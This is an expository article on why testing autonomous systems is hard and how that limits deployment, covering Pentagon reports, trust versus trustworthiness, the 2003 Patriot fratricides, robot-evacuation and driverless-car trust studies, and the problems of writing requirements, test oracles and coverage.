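# Trustworthiness and the Testing of Autonomous Systems as a Barrier to Deployment

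## Autonomous systems, their testing, and the claim that trust holds them back

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses among courses of action to reach a goal without continuous human control. Examples include self-driving cars, aircraft and ships that plan their own routes, some weapons, and AI agents (programs built on an AI model that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and memory). Engineers test such systems before deployment, and someone then decides whether to deploy them, based largely on the test results.

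For more than a decade, advisers to the US military have argued that engineers can often build an autonomous system but can't show convincingly enough that it will behave acceptably without human control. As a result, they say, the system tends to stay in the laboratory or keep a person at the controls. Engineers and regulators have said similar things about driverless cars and civil aircraft, but the claim is easiest to trace in the Pentagon's papers.

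### Automated and autonomous

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, calls a system automated if it runs on prescriptive rules that allow no deviation. To count as autonomous, a system must be able to put together several possible courses of action and choose one, based on its information about the world, itself and the situation.

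A simple autopilot, which holds the heading and altitude a pilot has set, is automated but not autonomous. Nielsen (2015), who also co-chaired the Board's 2016 study, gave autopilots and automated drug manufacturing as examples of machines that fall short of autonomy in *Autonomous System Challenges*. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for people who test military systems during development, uses a driverless ground vehicle as a worked example of an autonomous system. The vehicle has to stay on the road, avoid potholes, animals and other traffic, obey signals and right-of-way rules, cope with closures and flaggers, and still find a route to its cargo's destination. Nobody could write a fixed response for every combination of these conditions.

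In practice, people draw the boundary between automatic and autonomous systems loosely. The 2016 study lists "autopilot drones" among autonomous vehicles, and an earlier report, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), defined autonomy broadly enough to include automatic actions. The 2012 report also urged the Pentagon to stop ranking systems by "level of autonomy", because a single system can leave one function to the computer and another to a person at the same moment. A driverless vehicle, for example, might drive itself along clear roads, pull over when it detects a construction crew, signal a control room for a remote driver to take it through, and then resume driving itself. A tester needs to know which decisions the machine makes and in what circumstances, and a single grade for the whole vehicle doesn't provide that information.

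The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomy, the delegation of a task to a machine, from artificial intelligence, which is one means of carrying out the task. A vehicle's camera software might use machine learning (software that learns from data without explicit programming) while its route planner follows complicated hand-written rules. A vehicle with no machine learning could still be autonomous. The Board's 2016 study covered robots and vehicles as well as software that plans or advises, which it called "autonomy at rest". The 2025 guidebook covers only systems that act physically, so its advice applies to purely software agents by analogy at best.

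### Who tests, who judges and who decides

Testing means collecting evidence about how a system behaves, and evaluation means judging that evidence against stated criteria. Engineers divide evaluation into verification, which checks whether the system meets its written specification, and validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. For example, a driverless supply truck could meet a specification that requires it to stop for any object on the road, but still be useless to an army because it stops for every plastic bag.

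Developmental testing takes place during design and construction to find faults and check that the system meets its requirements. The contractor does some of it and independent government teams do the rest. Pentagon rules have it begin while officials are still writing the requirements, so that testers can object to any that nobody could measure. The Department of Defense concedes, however, that testers on traditional programmes have often had little involvement that early. In operational testing, which comes later, typical users try to carry out missions with the finished system under realistic conditions before the military fields it, or issues it to the forces for use. With the supply truck, developmental testers might run the camera software on recorded video and then drive the whole vehicle round a closed course. Operational testers would give it to an ordinary transport unit and see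 whether the supplies arrive at night, in the rain, with somebody jamming the truck's satellite navigation.

The people who run the tests don't make the final decision. For autonomous weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets out the procedure. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons but requires two rounds of senior approval. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the proposal before formal development starts. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

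Those officials depend on what the test teams tell them. The Department wants the teams to report the conditions under which a system works, those under which it is ineffective or unsafe, and those under which its performance is unknown. The Defense Science Board (2024) similarly described testing as part of an engineering process that yields military capabilities with "sufficient confidence" for use in complex environments. Deciding how much confidence is sufficient is a separate job from measuring how a system performs.

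### What the operator used to do

No test programme covers everything that could happen to a truck or a fighter aircraft, but it doesn't have to when a competent person is at the controls. In 2016 the Defense Science Board pointed out that humans continuously monitor most military systems and correct them when they don't perform as wanted. An autonomous system may spend periods with little or no communication, when it must respond in known ways to the full range of conditions it was designed for. The Board concluded that conventional testing can't ensure this for every possible input. It proposed running thousands of simulated cases, measuring performance statistically, and then using real-world tests to check the simulation at the extremes.

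The Pentagon's testers use the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), originally a model of military decision-making, to analyse the work that a human operator would otherwise do. The Department of Defense applies it to an autonomous undersea vehicle. The vehicle observes by using sensors to turn signals from the water into digital data. It orients by using software to compare the data with a stored model of the world and the mission settings, and to work out what each contact probably is. It decides by using algorithms to settle conflicts between possible behaviours and ration energy and time. It then acts by moving, transmitting or marking a target, and whatever it does changes what the sensors pick up next.

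Because each step feeds the next, a small fault early on can grow. Suppose a slightly miscalibrated sonar returns a blurred echo. The classifying software labels a mine as a rock, and the route planner, working as designed, steers close by. On a crewed vessel, someone might have questioned the echo. Both the sonar and the planner may have passed their tests, the sonar in quiet water and the planner with perfect labels as input. The Department warns that testing components on ideal inputs leads people to overestimate a system, and that an integrated system can fail even when all its components are "fully functioning".

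According to the Department, removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Operators spend years learning to avoid and limit the risks of the machines they run. Engineers now have to build that knowledge into the design, and testers have to check whether they succeeded. The Department also notes that, even with highly trained operators, accidents with its systems kill multiple people every year and destroy millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

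Pentagon documents distinguish three arrangements for human oversight. With a human in the loop, the machine recommends and a person approves or rejects. With a human on the loop, a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. With a human out of the loop, the machine operates with no oversight. One system can move between all three during a mission. Testers therefore have to examine the handovers too, including cases where the design expects a person to step in and nobody does.

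A person who is formally in charge may also contribute very little. In missile defence, the time to respond to an incoming munition can be so short that the operator either accepts whatever the system recommends or refuses to trust it at all, without exercising judgement in either case. In 2016 the Defense Science Board described a related difficulty, which it called well documented, that people who are busy with another task do badly when an automated process suddenly hands them a complex problem to diagnose. So the burden on designers and testers can grow well before anyone formally removes the operator.

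### How the claim developed

The 2012 task force set out to explain why the US military was using less autonomy than it could. It found that proven functions were underused, including automatic take-off and landing, path planning, and automatic return to base when a vehicle loses communications. In the report's covering letter, the chairman of the Defense Science Board named the key obstacles as poor design, uncoordinated research across the services, and the urgent dispatch of unmanned systems to war zones without the time or resources to work out how to use them or to train people. The chairman did not list trust, but the task force's co-chairs did in their own letter, citing operators' lack of trust that a given system would operate as intended, alongside inadequate support and training. Trust gets more weight in the body of the report, which says that the difficulties commanders and operators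 have with autonomous software, taken together, amount to a lack of trust that it will work as intended in all situations.

The press picked up on the distrust. Lawfare's *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems*, a short commentary, quoted the journalist Spencer Ackerman's description of a "cloud of distrust and misunderstanding" over the robots the Pentagon already had.

The task force also reported that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release to the field. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had pushed prototypes into use first. The task force wrote that testers used to checking every individual requirement would struggle with software that interacts with a changing environment and doesn't always respond the same way. It asked for a research programme on how to define test cases and expected results when no one can list all the conditions,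 how to confirm that a system will perform as intended, and how to measure users' trust.

By 2016 trust, previously one item on a list, had become central to the argument. The Defense Science Board now called it "core to DoD's success in broader adoption of autonomy". The Board also added designers, testers, policymakers, lawmakers and the American public to the operators and commanders whose trust matters. The study's chapter on trust ends with the statement that later writers could most easily use as a premise, which is that without trust that systems will perform effectively and won't cause serious unintended harm, the military will not adopt them "except in extreme cases", such as missions that nothing else can perform.

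The Board gave several reasons why that trust is hard to establish. A machine may have different sensors from its human teammates and reach its conclusions in a very different way. It may not detect that it is operating outside the conditions it was built for. If it learns in service, its behaviour will change in ways that the engineers' initial checks did not cover, and the Board judged the Pentagon's existing test methods inadequate for software that learns. The US military had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40 per cent of its fleet, but the vast majority of its robots and unmanned vehicles were remotely controlled and not autonomous in the Board's sense.

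The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, surveyed academic work on testing autonomous and AI systems for a US–UK exchange. It found that the research relevant to defence was concentrated in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish properties of software, and it identified capability gaps that the research did not address. The Department of Defense later reported that participants at a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems picked safety as the most critical challenge.

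The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 says that defence leaders and the public ask of autonomous systems, "How can we trust the system?" It presents testing as a crucial part of the answer, because tests can establish trustworthiness (the system's actual fitness for a task, not how people feel about it), which helps to create trust. It then describes the obstacles to testing for trustworthiness in some forty pages, under two overarching headings and thirteen specific ones, from badly written requirements to components whose inner workings no one can inspect.

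The 2012 task force thought that images of computers taking uncontrolled action were limiting adoption in some cases, and it offered the reassurance that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level. The 2025 guidebook also covers systems that run with no human oversight. That reassurance does not apply to them, so trust in them depends more on testing.

### The argument

These documents support an argument that runs as follows:

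1. Those responsible for a system deploy it only if they have justified confidence in it.
2. For autonomous systems, that confidence must come mainly from test and evaluation.
3. Present test and evaluation cannot supply enough of it.

Therefore, lack of demonstrated trustworthiness is the main obstacle to deployment.

"Justified confidence" means a belief in the system's trustworthiness that rests on evidence and a sound argument. The claim that deployment requires it partly describes how officials behave and partly prescribes how they should. The Board's 2016 sentence comes closest to being a source for the claim, but it refers to trust, which people can have without good grounds. It also makes an exception for extreme cases, so how widely the requirement applies in wartime depends on how often such cases arise. Someone could challenge the premise by finding systems that went into service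 without justified confidence or systems that stayed out of service despite it.

The word "mainly" in the second premise leaves room for other grounds of confidence. With a conventional machine, officials can often draw on long experience of similar machines and count on the operator to catch what the tests missed. But the 2012 task force observed that operational experience with autonomous systems was lacking, and autonomy removes the operator. Careful design and monitors that watch the system while it runs also help, but someone still has to test whether they work.

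The third premise is about the present state of the art, so new methods could make it false. It also depends on the system, because how much evidence is enough varies. A program that plans the delivery of spare parts, where an expert can check each plan against the known inventory, needs far less evidence than a weapon that selects its own targets. This is why the Board recommended military logistics in 2016 as a place to try out new test methods.

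The conclusion includes the word "demonstrated" because a system may be fit for its task even though nobody can show it. Better tests would then remove the barrier to deployment without any change to the system, but if the system is unreliable, they would only confirm that it should not be deployed. The word "main" ranks missing evidence above everything else that keeps autonomous systems out of service, including the poor design, scattered research and hurried preparation that the Board's chairman put first in 2012. The three premises don't establish that ranking by themselves.

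## Trust, trustworthiness and justified confidence

The argument's first premise is about justified confidence in a system's trustworthiness, but the officials and advisers who made the argument mostly wrote about trust. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system whose failure would harm them. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and justified confidence in it depends on evidence. Any of the three can be present without the others.

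### What each term covers

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for people who test military systems, counts more than a hundred academic definitions of trust in technology. By its own definition, a person who trusts a machine gives it power over some of their goals, believing that they couldn't have achieved those goals better alone. This makes the person vulnerable if the machine fails, and someone who would lose nothing from its failure has no need to trust it.

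*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, sets three conditions for trustworthiness. When used correctly, the system must dependably do its job well and dependably avoid doing anything undesirable, and the people meant to work with it must dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that occasionally needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom fails the last condition, however well it drives otherwise. The Department of Defense's list starts with effective performance and also includes, among other things, safety, security, reliability, and the system's ability to report problems it cannot handle.

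Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues reviewed 128 works for *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (2026) and found no agreed list of characteristics of trustworthiness. They proposed a core of two parts. "Ability" means that the system dependably does what it should, and "assessability" means that the people concerned can check this and justify their confidence in it. They note that measures of assessability are less standardised than measures of ability.

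If the definition of trustworthiness includes assessability, a system that works perfectly but that nobody can evaluate would, awkwardly, not be fully trustworthy. The argument's conclusion separates a system's fitness from the demonstration of that fitness, and so does Tate's definition. Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts.

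Tate wrote in 2021 that autonomous systems would soon be in the same position as bridges in the early days of civil engineering, when builders often found it easier to put up a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear. Such a bridge might be sound, and people might cross it every day, without anyone having good grounds for confidence in it. Tate expected the use of autonomous systems to be limited in the same way, by people's ability to characterise trustworthiness and not by trustworthiness itself. This is close to the strongest form of the claim about deployment, but Tate named no system as an example.

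Good evidence can also support a false belief. Tate cites an earlier generation of software for reading medical images, which helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection, and patients' outcomes were worse in some cases. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A hospital that relied on the experiments would have had reasonable grounds for buying a product that didn't help. Justified confidence doesn't guarantee trust either, since a nervous passenger can accept the statistics on air safety and still refuse to board.

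### The Patriot missile system

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that detects, classifies and shoots at aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Trustworthiness means fitness for a particular task, so Patriot can illustrate every combination of trust and trustworthiness.

| | Fit for the task | Unfit for the task |
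|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Patriot against Iraqi ballistic missiles, 2003 | Patriot telling friendly aircraft from missiles, 2003; a faulty evacuation robot, 2016 |
| Not trusted | Patriot against ballistic missiles after the Air Force withdrew its authority to fire, 2003; probably some driverless taxis today | Patriot's automatic mode against aircraft, 1984 |

The Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984 and told units not to use the automatic mode. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, a memoir by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, recalls that early studies had found Patriot's software too "brittle" to handle ambiguous situations reliably. The Army's distrust was well founded. The automatic logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot worked lower down, in more crowded skies, where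 it was easier to mistake one object for another.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was delighted with the system. Hawley describes how self-congratulation turned into complacency and then into unwarranted trust. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers and urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious, without success.

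In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Patriot also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. Commanders then had units put their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before any shot, but left the system in automatic mode. Later, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile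 to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and Patriot wrongly shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Hawley counts only 11 missile engagements in total, however, and two of them (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. An operator deciding whether to believe a missile warning needs the 18 per cent figure. The Defense Science Board made the related point that, with some 60 Patriot units watching so many flights, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

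The Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board thought this training suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had enough time to examine the tracks and stop the engagements. Hawley agrees that over-reliance was a major cause, but thinks the crews acted as they were trained to and that the Army board was judging in hindsight when it recommended a reprimand for the directing officer.

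Trust was only one cause of the shoot-downs. The Defense Science Board also found that the electronic equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot batteries got little information from other radars. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shoot-downs as one of four cases for a theory that flaws in how the military acquires and develops software contribute to accidents. These explanations don't rule out overtrust, but the crews' trust in the software would have mattered much less if the identification equipment had worked.

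Razin and Alexander report that before the war the Army had carried out a few interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights, but that many flights during the war had features that none of these tests included. Hawley adds that some operational tests had produced the same kinds of incident and that the Army hadn't acted on them. The Army was therefore more confident than its favourable results justified, and it ignored some of the unfavourable ones.

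After the second shoot-down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred its crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Missile warnings often leave too little time to ask, so in practice the order took Patriot out of the war. Patriot could still hit real missiles as well as before, but commanders couldn't use that ability without trusting the classification software, because the system has to recognise a missile before it can shoot one down. As it turned out, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

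### Following a faulty robot

The Patriot crews had learned to trust their system through training. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to test whether people would also trust a machine they had just seen perform badly (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*). A robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and travelled in circles. The volunteers then filled in a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door while artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

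All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tested more obvious failures on small groups. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had entered.

The team had expected people to ignore a robot that had already performed badly, as participants had in computer simulations without a realistic emergency. The researchers suspect that under time pressure the robot became an authority figure. But the study had only 42 volunteers, most of them students, and people in a university building may have assumed that nobody would endanger them. Following a robot also isn't the same as trusting it. Razin and Alexander cite experiments suggesting that people under stress will follow a robot they neither trust nor consider competent.

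### The public and driverless cars

Surveys on driverless cars show the opposite attitude. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13 per cent of US drivers in a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, while six in ten were afraid to. Better understanding of the technology does not seem to have increased confidence. Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (2026) reports an index compiled by the research firm J.D. Power with a consortium at MIT. In 2026, 58 per cent of Americans could correctly define full automation, up from 43 per cent two years earlier, but public confidence stayed at 39 out of 100.

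Fear of driverless vehicles depends on the type of vehicle. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that drivers became more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains over the period, but less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars. Malfunction was their most common worry at every level of automation.

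Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. If that record holds up, many people undertrust this service. The surveys can't show how many, because their questions are mostly about self-driving vehicles in general. Someone might happily take a Waymo and still sensibly refuse a car from an unnamed manufacturer. Few respondents can judge from experience. Using a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026, Batur and Pendyala found that about one in fourteen had ridden in a driverless car.

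People may also distrust autonomous vehicles in general but overtrust a particular brand. Razin and Alexander note that in early 2022 the public trusted Tesla more than any other company to develop safe autonomous vehicles, while Tesla's cars were involved in 91 per cent of crashes related to self-driving. They take this as a sign of overtrust. The percentage is weak evidence on its own, since it doesn't account for how many miles each company's cars drove with self-driving software on.

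### Calibrated trust and how to measure it

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with a system's actual trustworthiness. John Lee and Katrina See made this idea central to a 2004 paper on trust in automation. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had already named the two ways calibration fails, calling over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". The Patriot shoot-downs involved misuse, while a commuter who refuses a driverless taxi that drives more safely than they do is an example of disuse.

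On this view, designers shouldn't try to maximize people's trust in a system. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors have a commercial interest in maximizing it, whereas testers should measure both trust and trustworthiness and compare them.

An operator's reliance on a system has to be compared with the system's correctness case by case. Suppose a system raises 100 alarms, of which 90 are correct. One operator accepts the 90 correct alarms and rejects the 10 false ones. Another accepts all 10 false alarms and 80 of the correct ones, and rejects the remaining 10. Both operators rely on the system 90 per cent of the time, which matches its accuracy, but the first judges every alarm correctly and the second judges only 80 correctly. A tester who recorded only how often each operator relied on the system would miss this difference.

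Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust, and researchers have proposed more than 60 of them for automation, robots and computers. Some establish only whether a person trusts the system, while others break trust into parts to find out why. Testers can repeat a short questionnaire during a task, but they have to give a long one before or after it. Questionnaires capture only what people are aware of. Behavioural measures record whether an operator accepts the machine's output, checks it or overrides it, but these can also mislead, because an overloaded operator may accept everything for lack of time to do anything else. Razin and Alexander therefore recommend combining questionnaires with behavioural and physiological measures. Even then, the tester has to know which of the machine's outputs were correct.

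A system doesn't need to be very reliable to win people's trust. Razin and Alexander, citing Lee and See, report that users can't initially form trust in a system if its performance is below a threshold of 70 to 85 per cent, depending on the task. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time could clear that threshold and still be far too unreliable to fire missiles.

### Whether testing can change users' trust

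According to Razin and Alexander, people first form trust from culture, reputation and brand, then adjust it through use. AAA Idaho's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern* quotes an official who expects some fears to fade as more people ride in driverless cars. But experience can also push trust too high. If a system fails once in 20,000 uses, most operators will see only successes. Hawley warns that long periods without trouble make people less vigilant. To calibrate their trust, users need to see some failures, or realistic imitations of them.

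Real failures don't have a predictable effect on trust. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports an earlier AAA survey in which the share of people afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63 to 71 per cent in a year, which AAA connected with highly publicised accidents. A failure in one function can also reduce trust in unrelated parts of a system, an effect known as contagion. Yet the volunteers in the evacuation experiment followed a robot that had led them astray a few minutes earlier. Time pressure may explain the difference, since survey respondents can take as long as they like to decide whether a machine is safe.

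Explanations also have mixed results. In a simulated evacuation, *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd if it explained itself. This helps only when the robot is right. Razin and Alexander cite research in which users didn't examine explanations critically and were reassured simply by being given one.

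Tate argues that no important kind of trust can be "built in" through design and testing alone. Operators also need training and time to get used to the system, and designers often have to find out by trial and error what information helps operators. The Department of Defense accepts part of this argument. Its guidebook covers how to measure personal trust in some cases, but leaves the effects of experience, education and personality to military leaders.

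Test results can still reach users indirectly. Operators who take part in an operational test gain experience with the system, and instructors can use the results to teach everyone else the system's limits. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the Patriot shoot-downs to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought this was an improvement but not enough. The Army hadn't made the training substantially longer, and in tests of later software, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

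US Air Force discussions in 2026 also emphasized practice. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, named simulations and exercises as the key to operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed aircraft that will fly with crewed fighters. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, stressed at an Air Force conference in September that airmen must trust their weapons when they have only seconds to respond. Hiatt's company sells such weapons, and the Patriot crews had too much of the trust that leads operators to fire quickly. Exercises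 would calibrate trust better if they included cases in which the right response is not to fire.

### Whose confidence the first premise needs

The people whose trust in a system matters want different things. Tate criticises a 2020 proposal that testing should "build trust" with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who uses it. The commander needs evidence good enough to authorise deployment, and the operator needs to know when to rely on the system. Máté and colleagues show that such needs can differ widely even for a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owners care whether it cleans properly and keeps its camera footage private, while a certification agency wants failure records and proof of electrical safety. When American Airlines brought back the redesigned Boeing 737 Max, it announced that the company's president and the captain's wife were on the first flight. This may have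 reassured passengers, but it gave regulators no evidence about the aircraft.

The first premise is about the people responsible for deployment, so it requires their justified confidence. Public trust can affect whether customers buy a system or lawmakers permit it, but it isn't evidence that the system works. Operators' trust is more directly relevant because of Tate's condition that people will dependably use the system correctly. Before approving a system like Patriot, officials need good reason to think that its crews will let it fire at a real missile and stop it from firing at a friendly aircraft.

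The premise still holds after the Patriot case as a rule for how officials should decide, but it does not describe what they did in that case. The Army sent Patriot to war in automatic mode because it trusted the system, despite warnings from its own researcher and from operational tests.

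## Defining acceptable behaviour and covering it with tests

Many of the flights that Patriot tracked in 2003 had features that none of the Army's earlier tests had included. Any autonomous system may meet conditions that its tests left out, and testers need three things before they can reduce that risk. The first is a specification, which states what the system must do. The second is an operating domain, which is the set of conditions (place, weather, traffic, mission, threat) in which the system must do it. The third is a test oracle, which is the rule or person that decides whether an observed behaviour was correct. These are easy to define for a fuel pump, where the specification gives a flow rate, the domain is a range of temperatures, and the oracle is a gauge.

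A driverless supply truck delivering a load to a depot might meet a repair crew on a two-lane road, where a worker waves it across the centre line into the oncoming lane. Following the worker would break the usual rule of the road, but if the truck kept to the rule, it would either drive into the works or wait until the crew left. The engineers gave the truck a goal and left it to find the steps, so they never specified a correct response to this situation for a tester to check against.

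### Writing the requirement

According to the Department of Defense, engineers can write workable requirements for a system's hardware, power and communications, but often not for its autonomous behaviour. It gives the example of a robot arm that has to avoid objects in its workspace while picking up a tool. Engineers without experience of autonomy tend either to strike out everything that looks untestable until only a vague aim remains, or to add detail until the designer has nothing left to decide. The details then contradict each other (the arm must touch no objects, but must grasp the tool) or depend on a list of objects that can never be complete.

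A requirement for the truck that is too broad might be "The truck shall pass through road works safely and without undue delay." If the truck waits forty minutes for the crew to take a break, two competent testers could disagree about whether it met the requirement.

A requirement that is too narrow might read: "The truck shall enter the opposing lane only when a person in an orange vest shows it a sign reading SLOW." The truck would be stuck behind a crew in yellow vests. The requirement also leaves out other traffic, so the truck could comply while driving head-on into a bus. If another requirement forbids crossing a solid centre line, no truck could meet both.

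A testable version needs more words:

> When a road worker directs traffic into the opposing lane on a paved two-lane road, by day or night, in rain of up to 10 mm an hour, the truck shall within 30 seconds either start to pass the works or stop and call a remote operator. While passing, it shall stay below 20 km/h, keep at least 1.5 metres from every person, and not enter the opposing lane while an oncoming vehicle occupies it. It shall pass the works without help in at least 90 of 100 trials.

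The figures are illustrative. The wording follows the Department's advice to specify the result rather than the method, set measurable goals, state which decisions the machine makes, and record the conditions the engineers have assumed. The designer decides how the truck recognises a worker.

Even this version limits only one kind of mistake. Software that treats every raised arm as an instruction will do well in the 100 trials but will also cross the centre line for a man hailing a taxi, while software that responds only to a perfect signal will ignore real crews. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar trade-off in Tesla's driver-assistance system. Its radar gave so many false alarms for stationary objects that the designers had the software ignore those objects and left the driver to watch for them. Two Teslas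 then ran into parked fire engines, probably while working as intended. The truck's requirement must therefore also limit how often the truck may cross the line when nobody has told it to.

### Hidden assumptions in the operating domain

The requirement's opening words, about paved roads and rain, describe part of the operating domain but leave much of it unstated. The requirement assumes that a second worker is holding back traffic at the far end and that the person waving is a road worker. In a war, that person could be an ambusher wearing a vest. Planners have traditionally left such assumptions out of their documents because human operators could fill them in. The Department wants them written out for autonomous systems, but concedes that nobody can know in advance the details of every scenario a system may meet.

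Traffic law doesn't define acceptable behaviour precisely enough to test. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers who have just overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can but not cut in, and the code gives no distance. Drivers also shouldn't pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down, so whether a manoeuvre complies depends partly on what the other driver does. Engineers have to add assumptions about other people's behaviour to turn either rule into a test, and the result is valid only if those assumptions hold. They can at least draft a list of conditions for a road vehicle, but nobody can do that for an AI agent that takes in whatever text it comes across.

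### Judging what the truck did

For a requirement like the one above, much of the oracle consists of a speed log, a tape measure and a stopwatch, which record only the outcome. Suppose the truck's camera software mistakes the worker for a post, the planner steers round the post, and the opposing lane happens to be empty. The truck meets every limit and passes the trial, although it never registered the signal. It might behave quite differently if a bus were coming the other way.

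Sparrow and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can verify a complex system's decisions by treating it as a black box and checking only its mission results. They divide a decision into perception, reasoning and the selection of an action. If the truck refuses to move, it may have failed to detect the worker (perception), detected the worker but predicted that they were about to walk away (reasoning), or interpreted the signal correctly but ranked the centre-line rule above it (selection). Each fault needs a different repair. Sparrow and colleagues also listed possible faults in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, while the crash was still under investigation. The car might have mistaken the pedestrian for a plastic bag, misjudged their position, predicted that the road would be clear in time, or identified the danger and left the response to the safety driver.

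To tell such cases apart, testers have to record the machine's internal states and have an oracle for each stage. This is difficult because a machine's internal model of the world looks nothing like a person's, and what counts as an adequate model depends on the mission. A truck crossing empty desert doesn't need to represent hand signals. In a town, a model with no category for "person directing traffic" is incomplete even if everything in it is true, and better reasoning won't correct the omission.

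Learned components make this harder still. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), the survey for the US–UK exchange, points out that a trained network has no procedural logic to trace. A full record of its internal state is too complicated to understand, and a small extract usually explains too little. So an expert often has to judge whether the truck did the right thing for the right reason, which is feasible for a few dozen trials but not for millions.

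### Counting the combinations

Coverage is the share of relevant situations or behaviours that the tests exercise. Suppose the testers describe the road-works scene with ten factors, such as light, rain, road surface, oncoming traffic, and the worker's clothing, position and signal, and allow five values for each. This gives 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. If each run on a test track takes ten minutes, testing them all would take about 186 years of continuous driving.

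Based on its own lists of weather, terrain, background traffic, enemy actions and friendly forces, the Department expects billions to trillions of combinations for a real system. It also says that fast simulation can work through trillions of scenarios, but that methods able to examine so many rely on simplifying assumptions that reduce accuracy. Something must also judge every simulated run automatically, so the oracle problem remains.

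A huge number of combinations doesn't by itself rule out testing a modest random sample, since a poll of a thousand voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one. But a pollster has some idea of who the voters are, and Sparrow and colleagues think nobody is likely to know how often an autonomous system will meet each combination, even without an enemy trying to produce the awkward ones. This weakens the Defense Science Board's 2016 proposal for statistical testing in simulation, because the resulting percentage describes the mix of cases that somebody chose for the simulator. Driving on real roads supplies the real mix but takes a great many miles.

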